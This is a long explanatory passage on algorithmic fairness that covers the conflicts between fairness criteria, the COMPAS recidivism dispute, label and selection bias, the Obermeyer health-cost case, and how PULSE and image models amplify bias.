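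Under the identity, the lender can still choose which condition to give up, so it doesn't have to accept this particular gap. If it kept the predictive value at 80% and lowered group A's false positive rate to group B's 4.4%, the model would miss 82.5% of the defaulters in group A. If it instead let the predictive values differ and gave group B the error rates of group A, it would flag 280 creditworthy people in group B instead of 70. Only half of those flagged in group B would default, and nobody in group A would be better off. Chouldechova thinks that letting predictive values differ may still be the best option in some cases, and notes that a separate threshold for each group can achieve it. A more accurate model for group A would also shrink the gap. The identity doesn't show that the base rates are correct.

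Scores run into the same problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a score is calibrated in the strict sense, so that the average score in each group equals its base rate. Suppose also that defaulters have the same average score $m_1$ in both groups, and repayers the same average score $m_0$. Then

$$0.5 = 0.5\,m_1 + 0.5\,m_0, \qquad 0.2 = 0.2\,m_1 + 0.8\,m_0$$

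The only solution is $m_1=1$ and $m_0=0$, which means that the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. The share of a group that a model flags is $p(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. If both error rates are equal across groups but the base rate $p$ differs, these shares can match only if the model flags defaulters and repayers at the same rate, which makes it useless. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration at every threshold. They trace the debate to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found similar conflicts among definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests.

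Their main theorem is that no finite list of such conditions can certify a model as fair. If the groups' recorded features differ at all, a model that passes every condition on the list will fail some other one, even if the base rates are equal. This is a weaker objection to testing than it sounds, because the extra condition compares the groups' averages on some function of their features, and there may be no moral reason to care about that function.

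All these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models how people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. If good behaviour earns a large enough reward, the two groups' base rates can become equal, and then equal error rates and predictive parity are compatible. But when good behaviour is systematically harder for one group, this works only if the stakes differ by group. For example, a lender might have to offer group A a larger discount for repaying on time, which is also unequal treatment.

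### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that US courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, and as having reoffended if they were arrested again within two years.

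| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants because black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts. The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, says that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different base rates and that the conclusion of racial bias is false. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the score was calibrated by race. Chouldechova confirmed that it was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity for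 cut-offs of 4 and above, but found that its error rates differed by race across the range of cut-offs.

Both sides' figures were broadly right, and the identity explains how they could be. If black defendants had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, their false positive rate would still have been about 38%, because their rearrest rate was higher. A large gap was therefore unavoidable under those conditions. Unequal false positive rates alone don't prove that the program was defective, but this doesn't establish that predictive parity was the right condition to satisfy.

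The gap also persists among defendants with similar records. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Parity by race does not guarantee parity between other groups. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. By the kind of standard its developer, Northpointe, used, COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

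*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a data processing error that had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected predictive values, which depend on the proportion of people who reoffend. It barely changed the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from those who did. Correcting it therefore changes ProPublica's central comparison of error rates less than the predictive values that the developer relied on.

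### When the recorded outcome is the wrong yardstick

ProPublica and Northpointe both used rearrest as their measure of reoffending. Chouldechova warns that the two differ, citing FBI figures that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending must therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the error rates and predictive values are unreliable, and a larger sample won't fix this.

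Calibration and every measure in the earlier table except demographic parity take the recorded label as correct, so a model that copies biased decisions can pass these tests. Suppose 700 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 women who apply for loans would repay. Loan officers approve exactly those 700 men but only 500 of those 700 women. If a model learns to predict the officers' decisions perfectly, its error rates against those decisions are zero for both sexes. Yet it refuses 29% of the women who would repay and none of the men who would. Hellström and colleagues say that passing such a test shows only that the model is no more and no less biased than the real world.

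This model fails demographic parity because it approves 70% of men and 50% of women. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, sees a practical advantage in this measure because it needs no reliable record of true outcomes. But it relies instead on the strong assumption that the groups ought to receive the same decisions at the same rate. Hellström and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to apply this assumption to arrests for violent crime, where men are heavily over-represented.

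The choice of what to measure bias against has been described as one between "the world as it is", which suits a model used only to forecast a bank's decisions, and "the world as it should be", which suits one used to advise the bank. Google faced this choice with image searches for "CEO". Only 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women in 2018, and the results showed mostly men. Google has reportedly changed the algorithm to show more women, which makes the results a less accurate picture of the Fortune 500 but closer to an ideal.

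However, "the world as it should be" covers two different problems. Better measurement can fix measurement bias, as when an uncaught offender counts as law-abiding, but not historical bias.

Researchers can study errors in labels when they have a second, more trustworthy set of labels. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), researchers often admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Sariola and colleagues did measure it, using data from an audit study of age discrimination in hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that their classifiers looked unbiased on conventional measures after they equalised the base rates in the training data. Once they corrected the label bias in the test data, however, a 10% disparity remained, and in some conditions the direction of the measured discrimination reversed.

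Similar checks are possible in image segmentation, where a model marks which pixels belong to an object. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls the problem of scoring a model against biased labels the "biased ruler" effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted labels in a set of face photographs. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but it grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones. *False Confidence* (2026) found a further distortion when it scored a model for neck scans against labels that a closely related model had produced. The gap between age groups shrank, but the results also varied so much less that the smaller gap became statistically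 significant. These errors concern pixels rather than people, so the studies show that the effect is real but not how large it is in lending or sentencing.

Some measures of bias remain accurate despite some label errors. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses a case in which the data list some unqualified people as qualified. The people still listed as unqualified are a representative sample of the truly unqualified, so a model that accepts equal shares of them from each group also accepts equal shares of the truly unqualified. But a model that accepts equal shares of those listed as qualified may still accept unequal shares of the truly qualified, because the list includes some unqualified people. A tester who knows the direction of the errors can therefore choose a measure that the errors don't affect.

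### Matching the measure to a view of the world

People who want to avoid the same kind of discrimination may still disagree about which measure to use, because they hold different beliefs about the data. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, make these beliefs explicit. They distinguish the recorded label $Y$, such as rearrest, from the construct $Y'$, the quantity that actually matters, such as reoffending. They take two "worldviews" from Friedler and colleagues. Under "what you see is what you get", the records are accurate, so $Y'=Y$. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in $Y'$, so any difference between them in the records is an artefact.

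Yeom and Tschantz then define disparity amplification, which occurs in a yes-or-no decision when the gap between the groups' flag rates is larger than the gap in the construct. (Other authors use "bias amplification" for a comparison with the gap in the data.) Yeom and Tschantz hold that a worldview supports a test if a perfectly accurate model would pass the test and no model with disparity amplification would.

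| Test | If the groups are really equal | If the records are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Supported | Rules out amplification, but also a perfect model |
| Equalized odds | Amplification possible | Supported |
| Predictive parity | Amplification possible | Amplification possible |

The table assumes that only one worldview is true at a time. Choosing the wrong test can limit a model's accuracy. If the real default rates are 50% in one group and 20% in the other, a model that satisfies demographic parity can be at most 85% accurate, averaged over the two groups.

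Predictive parity does worst because it puts no limit on the gap between the groups' flag rates. Suppose a lender flags 1,980 of the 2,000 people in group A and only 20 of the 2,000 in group B. If 996 of those flagged in group A and 10 of those flagged in group B default, the predictive value is about 50% in both groups. The default rate among unflagged people can also match, at about 20%. The model then satisfies predictive parity although it flags 99% of one group and 1% of the other. This weakens Northpointe's defence, since a score can satisfy predictive parity and still reflect little more than group membership. ProPublica's test also has a weakness, because equal error rates rule out amplification only if arrest records are accurate.

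Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that their analysis covers only one kind of discrimination. A model that flagged half of each group would show no disparity amplification, even if it were right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. Traag and Waltman raise the more basic objection that equal error rates reproduce any disparity already in the outcome. Suppose racial bias lowers some people's incomes, and a bank accurately predicts credit limits from income. The records are correct and the prediction can be calibrated, but the prediction is still unfair by their definitions. They argue that no statistical condition can settle whether an effect is justified, because that is an ethical question.

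### Which verdicts the test data can support

Anyone with a model and labelled test data can calculate how large each gap is against the recorded labels, whether it exceeds chance, and which conditions cannot hold together at the observed base rates. Measuring demographic parity requires only the model's decisions and the applicants' groups. ProPublica and Northpointe could have agreed on all of this. To conclude from such a gap that the model is biased, one must also judge whether the labels are accurate, whether a real difference between the groups justifies different decisions, and which kind of error matters most. The first is a factual question that needs evidence from outside the test set, such as an audit study. The other two are at least partly moral.

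Judging a model doesn't always require knowing exactly how much of the recorded gap between groups is real. Yeom and Tschantz think neither of their two worldviews is likely to be true in practice, so they add a hybrid in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded gap is real. A model passes the matching test if the gap in its flag rates is at most $\alpha$ times the recorded gap. The lender's model flags 43.75% of group A and 17.5% of group B, a gap of 26.25 points, while the recorded default rates differ by 30 points. The model passes only if at least 87.5% of the recorded gap is real, so people who disagree about whether that much is real will reach different verdicts.

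COMPAS counts as biased at every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. By ProPublica's counts, it flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, while recorded rearrest rates differed by 12 points. A defender could still argue that arrest records understate the true difference, which the hybrid worldview doesn't allow for, or that the bias comes from the cut-off, since turning a score into a yes-or-no decision can itself widen a gap.

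## Does biased data always produce a biased model?

The common saying "bias in, bias out" means that a machine learning model trained on biased data will be biased in the same way. Suresh and Guttag's story of two colleagues gives a first reason to doubt that it is so simple. Adding more records of women fixed one colleague's model but did not fix the hiring model built by the other. In the 2019 version of the story, the first colleague is an engineer, and her model detects smiles in pictures.

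Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by splitting data collection into separate functions. The function $s$ selects people from the population, $r$ turns a person's true features into the recorded ones, and $t$ does the same for the label. Collecting more data changes only $s$. That was enough for the engineer, whose only problem was having too few pictures of women, but it couldn't help her co-worker, whose problem was in $t$ because his labels were people's ratings.

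Suppose 60% of the women who apply are qualified, but the raters call only 40% of the women applicants suitable. In a sample of 100 women, the share rated suitable will usually be between 30% and 50%. In a sample of 100,000 it will be almost exactly 40%, so the extra data only make the model's estimate of the wrong figure more precise.

Stinson likewise argues that adding examples of the missing people is the right way to fix selection bias only if no other bias is present. A data set of every person convicted of a crime may appear to have no gaps, but it is not a random sample of the people who commit crimes, because police and judges choose whom to search and whose testimony to believe.

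In the 1980s, a UK medical school used a computer program to select applicants, based on the school's past admission decisions. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the earlier selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program became biased by reproducing their choices. A British medical journal wrote that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system".

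### How prejudiced searches can produce a lenient model

Prejudice can also affect which outcomes enter the data while leaving the recorded outcomes accurate. Rambachan and Roth (2020) analyse this case in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, using the example of a model trained on police searches to predict which pedestrians are carrying contraband. The data show whether a person was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them. This is the selective labels problem, which lenders also have with the applicants they reject.

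In the model, each pedestrian has recorded features $X$, such as age and the place of the stop. $R$ is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one, and $Y$ is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. The officer also sees things that nobody records, such as how the person behaves, and these are $U$. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and every search costs $c$. A prejudiced officer acts as though searching a Black pedestrian brought an extra benefit $\tau$. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The officer therefore searches when

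$$P(Y=1 \mid X, U, R) \;\geq\; c - \tau R$$

Suppose 100 Black pedestrians have identical recorded features. Judging by their behavior, officers estimate that 10 of them each have a 60% risk of carrying contraband, 30 have a 20% risk, and 60 have a 5% risk. These estimates are right, so $6 + 6 + 3 = 15$ of the pedestrians are carrying contraband. The table uses $c = 0.4$ and shows what happens as the officers become more prejudiced, and what three models would predict for a Black pedestrian with these features.

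| Prejudice $\tau$ | Search threshold | Searched | Found with contraband | Model of contraband, trained on the searched | Model of the search decision | Model that counts the unsearched as innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 100% | 15% |

Unprejudiced officers search only the ten people who look most suspicious. A model trained on those searches has no access to $U$, so it predicts a 60% risk for everyone with these features, four times the true rate. Prejudiced officers also search people who look less suspicious, most of whom are innocent, so the predicted risk falls to 30%, and to 15% once the officers search everybody. The model becomes more favourable to a group as the officers become more prejudiced against it, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

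Their general proof follows the same steps. Let $\mu$ be the average risk for people with the same recorded features, here 15%, and let $U^*$ be the amount by which the officer's estimate for a person differs from $\mu$. In the example, $U^*$ is +45, +5 or −10 percentage points. The model's prediction is

$$\mu + E\left[\,U^* \mid U^* \geq c - \tau - \mu\,\right]$$

The second term is the average of $U^*$ among the people searched. A larger $\tau$ lowers the threshold for being searched, which adds people with a smaller $U^*$, so the average falls or stays the same.

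If we add 100 white pedestrians with the same features and risks, and their search threshold stays at 0.4, the model always predicts 60% for them. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and the police search everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, they will search all of these white pedestrians and none of the Black ones, though both groups carry contraband equally often. The model is still biased, but in the opposite direction from the officers. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether such a model is fair. They argue only that if it is too harsh on Black pedestrians, a model trained on unprejudiced searches would be even harsher.

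A tester who used only search records would not notice any of this. Of the Black pedestrians searched, 30% had contraband, and the model predicts 30%. For the white pedestrians searched, both figures are 60%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. The same thing happens with loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of a credit model's accuracy and fairness among all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparity only among accepted people, and suggests using a second model to fill in the missing labels. That helps only if the second model is right about the rejected people. In the pedestrian example, a second model trained on the same searches would predict 30% for Black pedestrians who weren't searched and 60%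 for white pedestrians who weren't searched.

### When a different target brings the bias back

The last two columns of the table show the results when the model instead predicts the search decision, using data on everyone the police stopped. Its prediction for Black pedestrians rises from 10% to 40% and then 100% as the officers become more prejudiced, so the model inherits their bias. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software often use the human decision as the label, as the medical school did.

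A model can also treat everyone the police did not search as innocent, an approach common in some medical applications. The predicted risk for Black pedestrians then rises from 6% to 15% when officers search all of them, and 15% is the correct figure. The bias is in the prediction for white pedestrians, which stays at 6% because officers did not search most of those who carried contraband.

In both cases prejudice changes the label. In the reversal case it changes only which people have a label.

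The reversal also occurs when prejudice leads to fewer labels for a group. A hiring manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants will hire only those who seem exceptionally good. Few of them enter the data, but those who do perform well, so a model trained on the performance of past employees will rate Black applicants highly. The model's estimates become less accurate as the prejudice grows, but the errors favour Black applicants. Conversely, if a manager deliberately favours a group and hires more of its weaker applicants, the model will rate that group lower.

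However, an employer might not want the reversing model. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits of a firm that predicts qualification from past hires (the reversing model) with those of a firm that predicts past hiring decisions (the inheriting model). The reversing model earns more until prejudice in the old data passes a single threshold, above which the inheriting model earns more. This is probably because, under heavy prejudice, the reversing model was trained only on outstanding people from the group and so overrates the rest, while the inheriting model hires few people and avoids the losses. Market pressure therefore won't reliably push firms towards the reversing model, and is least likely to do so where past prejudice was worst.

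### How far the reversal result reaches

Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme for 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They kept only the people whom officers had searched. The recorded features were age, sex, build, time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, for example that the person was carrying a suspicious object, served as $U$.

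They first fitted a model of contraband that used all of this information. On a separate part of the data, they then treated searched people as unsearched if their predicted risk fell below a chosen threshold. They set different thresholds for Black and white people, which let them vary the Black share of searches from 80% to 95% while always counting half of the sample as searched. They then trained new models without the stated reasons. As the simulated prejudice grew, models that predicted contraband among the searched placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while models that predicted the search decision or counted the unsearched as innocent placed more Black people there.

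The simulation shows that the effect still occurs in a finite sample with real features. We can't use it to estimate how strong the effect is in practice, because the prejudice was artificial and real officers had already chosen everyone in the data.

The result also depends on several assumptions. If officers used only what the data record, the model's prediction for any set of features would not depend on their prejudice. If officers held false stereotypes, or judged one group less accurately than the other, the result might differ. Random errors in their judgement do not overturn the result under fairly mild conditions. Leaving race out of the model can overturn the result, unless the other features reveal race.

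Above all, the labels must be accurate. In the example with $\tau = 0.3$, officers searched 40 Black pedestrians and found contraband on 12. If they also planted evidence on 12 of the innocent ones, the data would show contraband on 24 out of 40, or 60%. The model would then predict the same risk for Black pedestrians as for white pedestrians, and a higher risk if officers planted evidence on more people. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that biased labels are a serious concern in many real settings.

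A follow-up paper, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), applies the argument to bail. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard for release, the Black defendants they release should be safer than the white ones, and a model trained on released defendants will learn this. But the example assumes that the groups are otherwise alike. In New York City between 2008 and 2013, judges released 69% of Black defendants and 76% of white defendants, yet 34% of the released Black defendants and 27% of the released white defendants later missed a court date or were rearrested.

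These New York figures come from *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, in which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) measured the bias of a model trained on released defendants. To do that, they needed to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigns judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release 85% or more of defendants, so misconduct among the people those judges release is close to the rate for all defendants. The researchers extended the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everybody.

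The model used 12 features and left out race. Arnold and colleagues found that, among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, Black defendants' scores were 2.5 percentage points (about 8%) higher. When they corrected the model for selective labels, its mean squared error fell by about 12.5%, but the racial gap hardly changed.

They trace the gap to the features. For a model that adds up weighted features, the gap equals

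$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k \beta_k$$

where $\beta_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ and $\Gamma_k$ is the difference in that feature between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose such Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction, and a conviction adds 0.1 to the score. This feature then adds one point to the gap. In the New York data nearly all the features pushed Black defendants' scores up.

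This means that selective labels alone don't make a model lenient. It doesn't refute Rambachan and Roth, whose theorem describes how a model changes as prejudice in selection grows and allows for other biases. It is less clear that the features themselves are biased, because comparing people with the same outcome is closely related to equalized odds, and even accurate features can produce a gap on such a measure when base rates differ.

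### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Data can bias a model even when every entry is correct and nobody is missing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The extra care is meant for patients with complex health needs, but the program predicts how much a patient's care will cost.

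Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

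The score was a nearly unbiased prediction of cost. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, mistrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. The program did not use race, but even an accurate forecast of cost understates the needs of people who receive less care.

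To test whether the target was responsible, they trained three new models on the same features and changed only the label.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

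Choosing a different label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but changed how well the models found costly patients much less. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one hospital and beyond race. In a national survey for 2015 and 2016, *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found that among the people with the highest medical spending, Black people were considerably sicker than white people. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) returned to the original case and converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions.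 This prediction underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients', when the average patient had 1.35 conditions. The same wrong target can also favour a group. A model trained on cost overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while a model trained on health did not.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this model bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* holds that the decisive problem was "not model bias in the conventional sense" but a mismatch between target and proxy. In Hellström and colleagues' terms, the mismatch is a specification bias, and the skewed scores are the model bias it produced. Whether predicting cost was a mistake is also disputed. Rambachan and colleagues point out that cost may be exactly what hospitals and insurers want to predict, even though society cares about health. For a hospital that wanted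 only to forecast costs, the model would have been almost unbiased.

### Which biases get through

The cases so far each involve one kind of bias. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared several by deliberately adding bias to seven data sets. They deleted members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and left the test data unchanged. They measured how much more often the model recognised deserving members of the advantaged group than deserving members of the disadvantaged group. The table gives this gap for four of their eight comparisons. The last column shows how well a person's group can be predicted from the other features, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

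| Data | Original gap | Group deleted | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by gender) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| NIH (chest disease, by gender) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment, by race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

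Deleting a group from the training data usually changed little. On the COMPAS data, a model trained without any Black defendants was about as unequal as one trained with them. Wrong labels did much more damage, but only where other features revealed who belonged to the group. A model that can infer that an applicant is probably a woman can learn to lower its predictions for women in particular; otherwise, the wrong labels lower its predictions for everyone. On Folktables, the model recognised fewer deserving people in both groups, so the bias in the data appeared largely as lower accuracy. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025), which simulated recruitment, likewise found that removing a sensitive variable helped little when closely correlated ones remained.

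The choice of features matters in a similar way when the target is a poor proxy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the public version of the health-cost data and concluded that leaving out some predictors can make a model more accurate about need and more equitable. A feature may improve a forecast of cost by revealing who gets less care, but a forecast of need should not be lower for people because they get less care.

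The finding on missing groups seems to contradict the smile detector example. A likely explanation is that in most of these data sets the same features predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn about one group from the other. This is less true of pictures. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers, came from the United States, and only 2.1% came from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from India and Pakistan, whose clothes may look quite different from those of American bridegrooms.

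Ceccon and colleagues also tested what the co-worker with the hiring model did, which was to add people from a group whose labels are biased. When they changed a fifth of the group's favourable labels, including the group made the gap larger than leaving it out in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference was in the income data, where including unmarried and divorced people with partly wrong labels widened the gap by 0.13. The co-worker's extra records changed nothing, but they could have made his model worse for women.

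## Can learning add bias that the data do not contain?

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a blurred picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that produces sharp faces from blurred ones, and it returned a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the program's network had been trained on mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias".

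According to The Gradient, LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause. He listed the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it minimises and the way people deploy it as causes. But he thought data were the main cause in modern systems, because networks now learn their own features from raw input instead of using features that people design. He thought that choosing one type of network over another would not in itself bias a system towards people of a certain type. He recommended showing the network each category equally often during training, and the researcher Alex Rubinsteyn objected that this is an algorithmic choice too. Gebru was talking about harms, a broader subject than the source of a model's errors. Researchers can test where the errors come from by holding the data fixed and changing something else.

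### What PULSE added to its data

PULSE, which is not itself trained, searches the faces that a separate trained network, StyleGAN, can produce until it finds one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred picture. Many different faces match, so the result depends on how PULSE searches as well as on what StyleGAN has learned.

After the dispute, the program's developers, Menon, Damian and colleagues, reported in *PULSE* (2020) that neither searching a different region nor starting from more random points seemed to reduce the bias. They attributed most of the bias to StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% were Black. The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed, and got more non-white faces from the Obama picture by searching the same StyleGAN differently, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020).

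Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ran a controlled experiment with pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one generator on 20% cats and another on 80% cats, and shrank test pictures to 8 by 8 pixels. They then used each generator to reconstruct the pictures with two methods, PULSE and posterior sampling. Posterior sampling draws a picture at random according to how probable each one is, given the shrunken picture.

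| Generator's training data | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

LeCun was right that the direction of the bias follows the data, since it reverses when cats become the majority. But the size of the bias depends on the method. With the first generator, cats made up 20% of the test pictures, 5% of PULSE's output and 18% of posterior sampling's output.

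Jalal and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose 80% of pictures show dogs, and even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that such a blur shows a dog is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A program that always gives the most probable answer will therefore output "dog" every time, which raises the share of dogs from 80% to 100%. Posterior sampling avoids this, but it still misclassifies 56% of the cats and only 12% of the dogs, because it equalises the number of errors in the two classes, not their error rates.

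The search method is a design choice, not a learning step, so this experiment alone doesn't show that learning adds bias. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, made the wider case in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Hooker accepts that data matter but doubts that developers can remove all the bias from them. Developers would have to know in advance which attributes will cause trouble, and have labels for those attributes and for every proxy. This is rarely possible with images, video or text. Some bias will therefore remain, and how much harm it does will depend on the model's design.

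Standard training rewards only overall accuracy. Hooker compares this to building a house from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Hooker adds that the belief that bias is a data problem allows people who design and train models to treat it as somebody else's job. How much this matters depends on how much design affects bias.

### Measuring bias amplification

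Bias amplification occurs when a disparity in a model's output is larger than the matching disparity in its data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) gives the best-known example. In the training pictures of cooking, the cook was a woman about 67% of the time. The model, which predicted both the activity and the person's gender, labeled the cook a woman about 84% of the time.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in the measure behind this result. They reanalysed the 2017 model's predictions for COCO, another collection of pictures. Men appear in 56% of the COCO pictures with an oven, so the old measure treated ovens as associated with men. But men make up 71% of the people in the collection, so ovens are associated with women. When the model strengthened the association with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

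The old measure also couldn't identify which prediction was at fault. Men appear in 70% of the pictures with a keyboard, but in 83% of the model's keyboard predictions. The error was in the model's gender predictions, because it labeled the person a man in 78% of the pictures that contained a keyboard. In pictures of men, it predicted too few keyboards, not too many. Improving the keyboard detector would not have fixed the gender errors.

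Most of the measured amplification on COCO came from the model's decision threshold. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, but the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold so that the model predicted the correct share of men, and amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining. The 2017 paper's remedy had reduced it only to 0.021.

Their replacement measures each direction separately. For the influence of group on the predicted task, it is

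$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a,t} s_{at}\left[P(\hat{T}_t=1 \mid A_a=1) - P(T_t=1 \mid A_a=1)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups and $n$ the number of tasks. $T_t$ and $\hat{T}_t$ are the true and predicted labels for task $t$. The sign $s_{at}$ is $+1$ if group $a$ and task $t$ occur together more often than they would by chance, and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose that in a set of pictures, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting, and a model predicts painting for 90% of the women and 10% of the men. Each group contributes 0.15, so the amplification is 0.15.

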